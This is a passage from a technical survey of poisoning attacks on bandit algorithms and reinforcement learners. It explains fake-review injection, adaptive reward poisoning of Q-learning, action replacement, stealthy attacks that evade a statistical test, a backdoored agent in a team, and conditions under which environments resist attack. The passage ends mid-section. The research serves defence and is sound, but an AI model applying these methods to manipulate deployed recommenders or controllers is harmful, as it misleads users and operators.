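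The attacks by Garcelon and colleagues and by Ma and Zhou keep rewards within the valid range, which shows that bounded rewards do not prevent poisoning in general. As with an attack on an initial log, success depends on how far the target's true average lies above the lowest possible reward. If the attacker sets every rival's reward to the minimum, UCB still returns to each rival until that rival's bonus falls below about this distance. With σ = 0.5, a million rounds and a distance of 0.1, this takes about 3,100 pulls of each rival.

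*Glitter*, the film that Zeng and colleagues promoted, is much closer to the minimum, since only 1.6% of viewers rated it positively. They also tested an online attacker who changed every positive rating of a rival film to a negative one. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing other films nearly half the time. This is because each of the nine rivals must be pulled about 53,000 times before its bonus falls to 0.024, the sum of *Glitter*'s average (0.016) and bonus (0.008). The attacker therefore has to promote the target as well, as in Zeng and colleagues' attack on the initial log and in Ma and Zhou's harder case. Lowering the rivals' rewards works better than raising the target's only if the target's average is far enough above the minimum.

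Attackers also have limited access to the data. They cannot rewrite the reviews of thousands of real customers as they arrive, but they can open fake accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds fake records during online learning and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. Each fake reward must be valid, but it can be for any arm, including one the learner did not choose.

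The attacker waits until UCB has pulled a rival ln T / δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses, and then adds enough fake rewards of the minimum value to bring the rival's average below a threshold. The threshold is far enough below the target's average that the rival's bonus cannot make up the difference before round T. For a million rounds and δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 pulls. If the rival's average is then 0.6 and the threshold is 0.2, the attacker needs 692 fake zeros. The number of fake rewards grows with log T.

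With ten films and a million records, this attack made UCB recommend the least popular film 99.68% of the time. Adding the same number of fake records at random times did so only 0.02% of the time, so the attack's success depended on timing. Limiting the attacker to batches of ten, with a pause between batches, did not reduce the success rate.

The theorem behind the attack assumes that the target's average is far above the minimum. With the experiment's settings, the average would have to be at least 5.7, but the ratings only range from 0 to 1, so the theorem as stated does not cover them. Zeng and colleagues point out that a much weaker condition at the moment of injection is enough, and the experiment met it.

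The attack also relies on the learner receiving genuine feedback only about the arms it chooses. But a restaurant that the app never recommends may still get reviews from people who found it on their own. If these reviews keep arriving at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fake ones at a steady rate too, and the total number of fake reviews would no longer be small.

### Attacks that pass a statistical test

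A sudden fall in an arm's rewards can reveal an attack. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose a simple test. After each round, the learner calculates an interval extending β(n) on either side of each arm's recorded average. Without an attack, all the intervals for an arm should contain its true average and so overlap. If they have no point in common, the learner concludes that someone has changed the rewards. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

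This test often catches the attacks by Jun and colleagues and by Liu and Shroff. Suppose two arms have true averages of 1 and 0, the target is the second, and σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before. Against UCB, Jun and colleagues' attacker leaves the first reward from each arm unchanged. If the first arm's first reward is 1, its first interval runs from 0.69 to 1.31. By the tenth pull, the attacker has pushed the arm's average below 0, so the upper end of the new interval is below 0.14 and the two intervals do not overlap.

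To avoid detection, the attacker must keep later intervals overlapping the first one, so in this example the first arm's average cannot settle below 0.69. Wang and colleagues proved that, against UCB and epsilon-greedy, an undetected attack will almost certainly fail if the first reward the learner records exceeds the target's true average by more than β(1). If the excess is smaller, they give an attack that avoids detection and is likely to succeed, and the total change to the rewards still grows only logarithmically.

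For most arms, this attack subtracts a fixed amount from every reward, including the first, so the rewards look like genuine ones with a lower average. The exception is the arm that the learner pulls first, because the attacker has not yet seen any other reward and cannot tell how much to subtract.

An attacker who knows the lowest possible reward can probably get around this. From the first round, Garcelon and colleagues' attack replaces the rewards of all non-target arms with noise around that minimum, so their averages never shift. They consider the attack hard to detect without prior knowledge of the arms, although very low rewards would look suspicious in some applications. A learner with data from before the attack can compare each arm's old and new averages.

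## How is a reinforcement learner poisoned while it explores?

An attacker can steer a bandit algorithm just by making the other arms look worse than the target. A reinforcement learner with a table of Q-values must also reach the states where the attacker wants to change what it learns, because it updates the entry for a state and action only when it takes that action in that state. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied both parts of the problem for Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration.

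Their attacker knows the environment and the algorithm, and sees the learner's table in every round. After each action, the attacker can add any amount between −Δ and Δ to the reward before the learner receives it. Zhang and colleagues define the cost of an attack as the number of rounds in which the learner's table does not favour the target policy. A low-cost attack is therefore fast, but it may still change the rewards by large amounts.

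### How far limited changes can move the Q-values

If the attacker adds Δ to every reward, each Q-value rises by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which equals Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues proved that no attack can do more than this in the long run. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate, then after some time

Q*(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ),

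where Q* is the true Q-value under the best policy. The bound also covers adaptive attacks that never let the table settle.

In the two-state example, staying is worth 10, moving is worth 9 and γ is 0.9. An attacker who can change each reward by at most 0.04 can move each Q-value by at most 0.4. Staying then looks worth at least 9.6 and moving at most 9.4, so the attack fails. Zhang and colleagues derive four thresholds for Δ. The last column gives each threshold's value in this example when the attacker wants the learner to move in both states.

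| Threshold | Formula | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½(1 − γ) × smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state | Below it, the learner ends up with the truly best policy | 0.05 |
| Second | ½(1 − γ) × largest gap between the best action and the target action in any state | Below it, the attacker cannot make the target policy last | 0.05 |
| Third | ½(1 + γ) × the gap used for the second threshold | Above it, a fixed attack works | 0.95 |
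| Fourth | None (found by simulation) | Above it, a fast adaptive attack works | – |

A fixed attack changes the reward for a given state and action by the same amount, whatever the learner has learned so far. The third threshold is derived by working backwards from the Q-values, as in Ma and colleagues' proof for offline learners. The attacker aims for Q-values that are Δ/(1 + γ) higher than the originals for the target actions and lower by the same amount for the others. Producing these Q-values never requires changing a reward by more than Δ, and the target action has the highest Q-value if 2Δ/(1 + γ) is larger than the original gap.

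The third threshold is 19 times the second when γ is 0.9, and what happens between them is unresolved in theory. In the two-state example, a fixed attack works once Δ exceeds 0.5, because adding slightly more than 0.5 to the reward for moving and subtracting the same amount from the reward for staying makes moving the better choice. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an exact condition for one family of environments.

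Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study attacks on Q-learning that they call "stealthy" because the false signal for a given state and action never varies. They prove that the learner's table still converges under such an attack, but to the Q-values of the falsified environment, so an attacker who knows the environment can calculate the outcome in advance. They also give conditions under which an attacker can impose any policy by falsifying the signals in only some of the states. In one of their examples, a drone's reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by GPS, so someone who fakes the GPS signal can change the reward without touching the drone's software.

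### Leading the learner from state to state

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. The learner starts next to the goal and can move left or right. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The best policy is to go right everywhere. The attacker wants the learner to follow this policy except in the leftmost state, where it should go left and keep hitting the wall.

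In the leftmost state, going right is worth 0.3851 and going left is worth 0.2466, a gap of 0.1385. The first two thresholds are each 0.05 times this gap, or 0.0069, and the third is 0.95 times the gap, or 0.132. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that the fourth is 1.

A fixed attack is slow here because its rewards must make right the best move in every state on the way to the leftmost one. The learner therefore gets there only through random exploration, which moves it left on one step in 20 when ε is 0.1. Solving Zhang and colleagues' equations for this random walk gives an average of about 8,000 steps before the learner first reaches the leftmost state, and each state added to the chain multiplies that average by about 19.

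The adaptive attack avoids the wait by giving the learner temporary policies:

1. The attacker first makes going left look best everywhere, which brings the learner to the leftmost state and teaches it to go left there.
2. The attacker then teaches it to go right in the second state from the left, while the states nearer the goal still send it left.
3. The attacker continues in this way towards the goal, without undoing what the learner has already learned.

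The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to go right in the second state, the learner would rarely reach the leftmost state.

At each step, the attacker changes the reward by just enough to give the desired action the highest value after a single update. This change can be large. In the experiments, each update moved an entry 90% of the way to its target value. When the learner first steps into the goal, it earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which would raise the entry for going right from 0 to 0.81. If the entry for going left is still 0, the attacker has to subtract slightly more than 0.9 from the reward to give left the higher value.

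| Attack on the chain | Δ | Rounds off the target policy, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |

The adaptive attacker in this table could make changes five times as large, so adaptivity alone does not explain the whole difference. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds of attack with Δ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, where 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. At 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. As Δ grew, adaptive attacks improved a great deal, while the best fixed attacks they found improved only a little. Watching the learner's table therefore helps mainly if the attacker can also make large changes.

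All the attacks in this experiment worked, even with Δ below the third and fourth thresholds, so exceeding those thresholds is sufficient but not necessary for success. Every value of Δ was well above 0.0069, so the results are consistent with the proof that attacks below that level fail. The experiment measured the attack cost over 100,000 rounds, so it cannot show whether the weakest attacks would have lasted indefinitely.

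### Is the fixed attack really exponentially slower?

Zhang and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can succeed in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, while fixed attacks "require exponential steps", but they don't prove that every fixed attack needs that many. They prove that the fixed attack behind the third threshold has an expected cost at most proportional to L⁵, where L is the number of steps the learner may need to try every action in every state. On the chain, L grows exponentially with the number of states. This is an upper limit for one attack, and no theorem rules out a faster fixed attack.

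For the adaptive attack, they prove that the expected cost is at most

k · S · A · H / (1 − ε) + A / (1 − ε) · (A / ε)ᵏ · D,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the maximum length of an attempt, and k the number of states in which the attacker wants a particular action. D is the average time that the fastest route takes between the two states farthest apart, allowing for random exploration. The bound requires Δ to be large enough that the attacker never has to cut a change short. With two actions and ε at 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20, so the bound is polynomial only if k grows very slowly, in proportion to log S at most. On the chain, the attacker has a preferred action in every state before the goal, so the polynomial guarantee does not cover longer and longer chains.

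The simulations are stronger evidence for the difference. On chains of 3 to 12 states, with Δ = 2, the cost of the best fixed attack found grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to the number of states.

The hand-designed adaptive attack can also be improved. Zhang and colleagues treated the attacker's task as another reinforcement learning problem, in which the state includes the victim's whole table and the action is the change to the reward. An attacker that learned from scratch did not impose all the target actions in any of four tests. When it started from the hand-designed attack and learned improvements, it shortened the attack on the five-state chain to 13 rounds. For one target policy on a 10-by-10 grid, it cut the time from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

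### Leaving the target actions alone

Zhang and colleagues' fixed attack also changes the rewards for the target actions, which makes the total change large for the same reason that raising the target arm's rewards does in a bandit problem. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) measure the size of the changes and avoid this large total. Their attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm, and assumes only that the learner is no-regret. The learner maximises its average reward per step, without discounting.

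The attacker shows the learner a false environment in which the target policy is best by a margin ε, but the target actions keep their true rewards. From the reward for any other action in a state, the attacker subtracts

(ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ, or nothing if this is negative.

Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is the average reward of a policy that takes the other action in this state and otherwise follows the target, and μ is the share of time the second policy spends in this state. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the target policy is best overall if it beats every policy that differs from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, this requires 100 comparisons instead of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1.

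In the two-state example, the smallest attack on a fixed log swapped the rewards for staying and moving. Suppose an online learner moves in 9,900 of 10,000 rounds under this attack. The attacker has to change the reward by 1 in every round, for a total change of 10,000. Subtracting 2 from the reward for staying and leaving the reward for moving unchanged gives the target policy the same margin, but the total change is only 200, because the learner stays in just 100 rounds. An attack that makes the smallest change to a fixed log can therefore change rewards far more than necessary when the learner collects its own data.

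Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds in which the learner deviates from the target is at most its regret plus a constant, divided by ε. The attacker's average cost per round therefore goes to zero, as it does against a no-regret bandit algorithm. They tested this in a four-state environment with UCRL, an established no-regret algorithm. The average cost fell over time when the attacker left the target actions alone, but not under the attacks that had the lowest cost in the offline setting.

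### Changing where actions lead

An attacker can also change the transitions between states. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a program that manages a shop's stock, where supply and demand determine the next state. Their attack makes non-target actions lead more often to the state that is worst for a learner following the target policy.

In this setting, an attacker can impose any target policy by changing the rewards, but not always by changing the transitions. If every action in every state earns the same reward, changing where the actions lead cannot make one policy better than another. In the four-state environment, attacks on rewards worked for every margin from 0 to 1, but attacks on transitions became impossible above 0.85.

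The best changes to transitions are also harder to calculate, because each change affects how much time the learner spends in every state. For 100 states, the calculation took 157 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for rewards. If the attacker leaves the transitions of the target actions alone, the problem becomes convex and solving it takes 1.2 seconds. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), covers learners that discount later rewards, such as Q-learning, and shows that attacking rewards and transitions together can require smaller changes.

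### Changing the learner's actions

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) considers an attacker who replaces the learner's action before the environment responds. For example, a car's learning program may choose to brake gently, but the attacker makes the car brake hard. The program then attributes the result to gentle braking. Liu and Lai measure the size of the attack by the number of actions the attacker replaces.

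One obvious attack is to swap the best action and the target action whenever the learner chooses either. The target action then produces the best results, so the learner adopts it. But the attacker has to replace nearly every action from then on, and the learner loses no reward, because the environment keeps receiving the best action.

In Liu and Lai's attack, an attacker who knows the environment lets the learner take the target action but replaces any other action with the worst one available, so every alternative looks worse than the target. The expected number of replacements is at most the learner's regret bound divided by Δmin, the smallest margin, across all states, by which the target action beats the worst action. If the regret bound is 1,000 and Δmin is 0.1, the attacker makes at most 10,000 replacements on average, regardless of how many steps the learner takes to accumulate that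 regret.

This attack fails if the target action is the worst one. In the two-state example, the attacker cannot make staying look worse than moving, because moving earns the least. If a third action, "wait", also left the learner in place but earned −1, the attacker could replace "stay" with "wait", so that staying would appear to earn −1 and moving would look best.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to find out which actions are bad while the attack is under way. Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, keeps an estimate of each action's Q-value under the target policy, with a margin of error. In an attempt of H steps, when the learner chooses a non-target action, the attacker does one of two things:

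- With probability 1/H, the attacker substitutes the action that might be worst, judging by the low end of its margin of error.
- Otherwise, the attacker substitutes the target action.

The attacker uses the second option because it needs to see what happens when the target policy runs to the end of an attempt. With H = 10, even a learner that always chose a non-target action would follow the target policy for nine steps in a row with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%.

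Liu and Lai proved that the number of replacements against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning with exploration bonuses, grows only with log T, where T is the total number of steps. But the constants in the bound are very large, and one term is proportional to H¹⁰ · S · A / Δmin². Their simulations used H = 10, ten states (S) and five actions (A), which makes H¹⁰ · S · A alone 500 billion, while the learner took 10 billion steps. The simulations are therefore more informative than the bound at this scale. In them, the number of replacements grew logarithmically for UCB-H and two other algorithms, and the black-box attack did nearly as well as a version that knew the environment. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to actions that vary continuously, such as the force on a brake.

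### Learning the environment from earlier victims

An attacker who changes rewards may also start without knowing the environment. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider many learners that face the same task one after another, such as personal assistants that each adapt to a user. The attacker doesn't know the environment or the learners' algorithms, and assumes only that the algorithms are no-regret.

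The attacker uses the first learners to explore the environment, replacing all their rewards with coin flips worth 0 or 1. All actions then have the same expected reward, but the learners have to keep trying each one because, given their data, a neglected action could still be the best. The attacker observes the true rewards and next states, and works out a range of environments consistent with them. It then changes the remaining learners' rewards in a way that would impose the target policy in every one of those environments.

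Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average cost per step over all the learners, including a penalty for each deviation from the target. The scouts have a high cost per step, but 10 scouts among 1,000 learners account for only 1% of the steps. With suitable settings, the average cost is not much higher than that of the best attack that knows the environment. However, the attack needs complete control over the scouts' rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues mention a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews on a shopping site, but that seller could hardly replace every reward the site's program receives.

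In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) describe an attacker that changes both rewards and transitions without knowing the environment. The attacker uses samples to estimate which small changes would bring the learner closer to the target policy, and improves the attack step by step. They tested the attack only in a maze.

### Choosing when to poison a deep reinforcement learner

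The methods so far mostly assume a small table of states and actions. Deep reinforcement learners use neural networks to handle problems with too many states to list in a table, such as controlling a simulated robot. Sun and colleagues attack deep policy-gradient learners, which learn from one batch of data at a time. The attacker can poison only a limited number of batches, so the choice of batches matters.

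Sun and colleagues' attack, VA2C-P, looks for moments when the learner is easy to push. They define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the data that would alter the resulting policy by more than a given amount. The attacker doesn't calculate this radius directly, but runs a test on each batch:

1. Calculate the policy that the learner would adopt after training on the true data.
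2. Find the most harmful changes to the batch within the size limit, and calculate the policy that the learner would adopt after training on the changed data.
3. Measure how far apart the two policies are.
4. Send the poisoned batch if this distance is large compared with those for earlier batches, and otherwise send the true one.

The attacker sets the threshold in the last step according to how much of the poisoning budget remains. Suppose the attacker may poison 30 of 100 batches and has poisoned 12 of the first 40. That leaves 18 for the remaining 60, or 30%, so the attacker poisons the next batch if its distance is in the top 30% of the distances seen so far.

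To find the most harmful changes, the attacker has to know which actions are good. The learner's estimates are unreliable because it has trained on false data, so the attacker trains a separate network on the true rewards and uses it to push the policy towards low-value actions. The attacker chooses each change only for its effect on the next update.

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy-gradient algorithms in five standard environments, from balancing a pole on a cart to running as a simulated cheetah. In almost every case, it reduced the learners' rewards more than an attack that chose its changes in the same way but poisoned random batches. Random changes to the rewards often had little effect and sometimes even helped the learner. The attack also taught learners to "always go right" in two environments.

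An older method, designed for deep Q-learning, mostly failed at this task. It alters the observed state until the target action becomes the learner's first choice. This is enough for a learner that always takes its first choice, but a policy-gradient learner samples its actions from its policy's probabilities. If the target action has a probability of 51%, the learner still takes a different action 49% of the time.

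VA2C-P also worked, though less well, when the attacker could not see the learner's policy and had to train an imitation of it. Sun and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but the attacker still knows which algorithm the learner uses, and needs to know it to calculate the next policy in the first two steps.

### A penalty that needs no model of the learner

Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a much simpler attack for an attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the environment's rewards and transitions. The attacker needs only a target policy and replaces each reward with

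reward − Δ · d(a, a†),

where a is the learner's action, a† is the target action in that state and d is the distance between them, from 0 to 1. If the actions are separate options, such as left and right, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. For continuous actions, the penalty shrinks gradually as the learner gets closer to the target, so the learner can find the target by small improvements. Xu and Singh call this the "adaptive target attack", but it is a fixed attack in the sense used above, because the penalty does not depend on what the learner has learned.

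The table shows some of the results. The target policies were either random or "expert", meaning as good as a learner could normally achieve. An attacker might choose an expert target because it performs well but also does something the operator would not want.

| Task and target | Δ | Average distance from target without attack | With attack | Average change to reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
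| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm), random | 5 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Cart-pole, expert | 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Hopping robot, random | 20 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Walking robot, expert | 30 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 |

In these experiments, the attack brought the learner closer to the target in all twelve combinations of task and target, but the learner did not always end up very close. Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited, yet some of the changes are large compared with the true rewards. A cart-pole learner normally earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so an average change of 1.20 is larger than the reward.

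The theory behind the attack assumes that the learner can learn the best policy in the falsified environment and that this policy is the target. The target is the best policy only if Δ is large enough, and an attacker who does not know the environment cannot calculate how large that is. In some of Xu and Singh's experiments, a smaller Δ left the learner about as far from the target as it would have been without an attack. The crude attack on a bandit algorithm that subtracts the same amount from every arm except the target has the same weakness.

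Xu and Singh also limited the total change the attacker could make. After the attacker reached the limit and stopped, the learner usually stayed near the target for a long time, because it rarely retried the actions that the attacker had penalised. An attack that also raised the rewards for target actions did worse. It used some of the allowed change at every step and reached the limit early, and the learner then found that the target actions earned less than before.

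On a simulated swimming robot, the penalty did about as well as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster. The comparison is rough, since the target policies always chose the same action and Xu and Singh had to adapt their attack to VA2C-P's limits. But the penalty worked without access to the learner's policy, which VA2C-P had. This suggests that an attacker can sometimes succeed without a detailed model of the victim.

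### Recent attacks and teams of learners

*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) studies reward poisoning of a deep reinforcement learner that controls equipment in a wireless network. The attacker waits until the learner's recent rewards are high, then reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it. This rule is adaptive but needs far less computation than VA2C-P. The attacker does not need a target policy because the goal is to make the learner fail in general.

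*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies a model that learns a new task from a record of its own attempts in its input, while its parameters stay fixed. An attacker can mislead the model by falsifying some of the rewards in that record. The method trains a separate attacker for each training task alongside the model, so each must respond to the other.

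When several learners work together, poisoning one can harm the rest, because its actions are part of the others' environment. *BLAST* (2025) studies a simulated chase in which a team has to surround and catch evaders, and one team member has a backdoor. In the run examined in detail, the other members' rewards fell while the backdoor was active. Most did not recover quickly afterwards, because the poisoned member had drawn some of its teammates into bad positions. The teammates' policies were clean, so inspecting them would not have revealed the cause.

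## When does the environment itself make poisoning too expensive?

If rewards can take any value, an attacker can steer an ordinary bandit algorithm to any target arm while the average amount of tampering per round goes to zero. In some other problems, the average cannot go to zero even if the learner has no defence, and the attacker has to keep tampering for as long as the learner runs. Researchers call this intrinsic robustness, and they call an environment attackable if an attack can succeed there with average tampering that goes to zero.

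### Arms that share weights

Suppose a shop tries prices of $10, $20 and $30, with true average profits of 3, 2 and 1. Its algorithm fits a straight line to the profits, and an attacker wants it to choose $20. If the attacker lowers the line to 1 at $10 and leaves it at 2 at $20, the line rises to 3 at $30. Lowering both ends also lowers the middle. The attacker can at best make the line flat, so that all three prices tie, and an algorithm with exploration bonuses then chooses the prices it has tried less often.

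In a linear bandit, each arm is described by a list of numbers, called features, and all arms share one set of weights. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives an example with three arms. An arm's reward is the weighted sum of its two features, and the true weights are (1, 1).

| Arm | Features | Reward with true weights (1, 1) | With weights (−2, 1) | With weights (0, 1) |
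|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival 1 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Rival 2 | (−1, 2) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The rivals' features add up to (0, 4), four times the target's, so their rewards always add up to four times the target's reward. While the target's reward is 1, at least one rival's reward is 2 or more. The attacker could push all the rewards below zero. With weights (0, −0.1), for example, the target's reward is −0.1 and each rival's is −0.2. But this requires lowering the target's reward by 1.1 in nearly every round, a total of about 11,000 over 10,000 rounds.

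Without rival 2, the weights (−2, 1) would be enough. The attacker would lower rival 1's reward by 3 whenever the learner tried it, and would never have to change the target's reward.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test. They consider all false weights that stay within a size limit and leave the target's reward unchanged, and find the largest margin by which any of them put the target ahead of its best rival. If this margin is positive, an attacker who knows the true weights can impose the target on any no-regret learner with only a small total change to the rewards. If it is zero or negative, LinUCB resists every attack that makes only a small total change. A successful attack of this kind would make LinUCB choose the target nearly all the time, so it would learn the target's true reward, and no weights consistent with that reward put the target ahead of every rival. In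 the example with three arms, the largest margin is 1 − 2 = −1. In an ordinary bandit problem, each arm has its own weight, so the largest margin is always positive.

Wang and colleagues describe attackability as a property of the environment, but the choice of learner matters too. An environment counts as robust if at least one no-regret learner resists attacks that make only small total changes to the rewards. If the shop used plain UCB, which keeps a separate average for each price, the attacker could lower the averages for $10 and $30 independently. The straight line protects the shop only because the learner relies on it. But if profits really did peak at $20, that learner would never learn this.

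Robustness also depends on the target. An attacker who wanted the shop to charge $30 would only have to tilt the line.

An attacker who does not know the weights can estimate what the test requires. For about the first √T of T rounds, the attacker falsifies all the rewards so that the target looks best, and records the target's true rewards. The attacker then runs the test and, if the margin is positive, starts the real attack. Against LinUCB, the total change to the rewards grows roughly as T^¾. The rewards shift abruptly between the two stages, which a learner that checks for such shifts could notice.

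### Choosing a combination

*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose several items at once, such as the roads in a route, and observe the outcome for each. The attacker gives the worst possible value to every observed item outside the target combination. The target is attackable if it then beats every other combination, and unattackable if some other combination still beats it.

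Suppose each road costs between 0 and 1 to use, and the target route has three roads that cost 0.9 each. If a rival route has only two roads, the attacker can raise its cost to at most 2, which is still below the target's 2.7. This obstacle does not arise when the task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible without loops. Every solution then has the same number of roads, so replacing one of the target's roads with a road that costs 1 never makes it cheaper. Nearly all targets are attackable in this problem and in a standard model of ranked search results.

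Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the shortest-route problem on a network of 1,892 points from the photo-sharing site Flickr. When the target routes were chosen at random, the attack cost grew more slowly than the number of rounds. When 100 target routes were picked to be unattackable, the cost grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and the learner hardly ever chose the target.

They also constructed a problem that is attackable only if the attacker knows the average outcomes in advance. Only one of its many possible targets can be imposed with little poisoning. To find it, an attacker without this knowledge has to lead the learner through the others, and each attempt multiplies the poisoning needed for the next. The proof covers one standard algorithm, but it shows that an attacker's ignorance can protect the learner. In ordinary and linear bandit problems, this ignorance doesn't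 affect whether an attack that needs little poisoning exists.

### When neither rewards nor actions are enough

In the route problem, the attacker fails because costs have an upper limit. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar obstacle for reinforcement learners. The learner makes repeated attempts, each with a fixed number of steps, and every reward, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1. To keep the total tampering low, the attacker may interfere only when the learner departs from the target action.

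The counterexample has two states, A and B, and two steps per attempt. Moving to the other state earns a reward of 1, while staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B. The attacker wants the learner to stay in whichever state it is in. The table shows what the learner observes if it starts in A and either stays for both steps or moves to B and then stays there.

| Attack when the learner moves | Stay, stay | Move, stay |
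|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| Report a reward of 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Replace "move" with "stay" | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Do both | 0.5 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

Changing only the reward fails because the learner still reaches B, where the target action earns 0.6. Changing only the action produces a tie at best. This is consistent with Liu and Lai's result on changing actions, because they assume that the target action is never the worst one available. Here, staying in A is the worst. Changing both works because the learner remains in A and appears to lose the first reward.

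The combined attack needs no knowledge of the environment. With each departure, the learner appears to lose the immediate reward of the target action, which is at least 0.25 here, so the number of departures is at most about four times the learner's regret. For a learner whose regret grows as √T over T attempts, the amount of manipulation the attack needs also grows as √T. Rangi and colleagues show that no attack can do substantially better against every such learner. If rewards can take any value, changing rewards alone is enough. In the example, reporting a reward of −1 for moving would lower the total for "move, stay" to −0.4.

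### An exact test for linear MDPs

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* extends the test for linear bandits to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a feature vector φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Any MDP small enough to store in a table is a special case, with a separate feature for each state-action pair.

The attacker knows the environment and looks for false reward weights θ′ for each step of an attempt. The test is to find the weights that

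maximise ε, subject to

Q′(s, π(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π(s),

φ(s, π(s)) · θ′ = φ(s, π(s)) · θ, and

‖θ′‖ ≤ √d.

π is the target policy, θ the true reward weights, d the number of features and Q′ the Q-value under the false rewards. The first two conditions apply in every state the target policy reaches.

- The first condition makes the target action better than every alternative by a margin of at least ε.
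- The second keeps the true rewards along the target policy's own path, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows it.
- The third limits the size of the false rewards. The limit can take other forms, such as a cap on each change like the one in the Q-learning thresholds.

The Q-values are sums of rewards along the target policy's path, so they are linear in θ′ and the problem is convex. If attempts can start in either state and rewards stay between 0 and 1, the largest margin in Rangi and colleagues' counterexample is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

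The restriction to states that the target policy reaches can matter a great deal. If every attempt in the counterexample started in A, the target policy would never reach B, so the attacker could also falsify the reward for staying in B. The attacker could then make staying in A the best choice at both steps by lowering all the other rewards to 0. Rangi and colleagues' rules forbid changing the reward for staying in B, because that is a target action.

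When the margin is positive, an attack can succeed with little tampering on average, for the same reason as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack on rewards. The attacker reports the false reward only when the learner departs from the target, and a no-regret learner seldom does so when departing seems to lower its reward by at least ε. Each change is also limited in size, so the average change per attempt goes to zero.

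For the converse, it is enough to find one no-regret learner that resists. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits Q-values as a linear function of the features, starting from the last step and working backwards, and adds exploration bonuses. It assumes that a cheap attack succeeds and derives a contradiction:

1. The learner follows the target policy in nearly every attempt, so it collects a huge number of records along that path. A cheap attack can falsify only a vanishing share of them, and the learner's Q-values for the target actions approach the true ones.
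2. Whenever the learner chooses a target action, that action's estimated Q-value plus its bonus must be at least as high as any alternative's.
3. The target action's bonus shrinks towards zero as records accumulate, so in the limit the estimated Q-values alone must put the target action level or ahead.
4. These estimates correspond to false reward weights that meet all three conditions with a margin of at least zero, which is impossible if the largest margin is negative.

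A separate argument covers a margin of exactly zero. The proof also requires LSVI-UCB to penalise large weights more heavily than the original does, but the modified algorithm is still no-regret.

### How well the test predicts attacks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so *When Can You Poison Rewards?* used CTRL, an algorithm that trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. Training involves chance, so each run produces different features and therefore a different version of the task. The test classified some versions as attackable and others as robust. For every task, the researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked a learner in each version for up to 20,000 attempts.

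They checked whether the total change to the rewards fell below a straight line fitted to its early growth, which suggests that the attack needs little tampering, and whether the learner ended up behaving roughly as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each measure agreed with the prediction.

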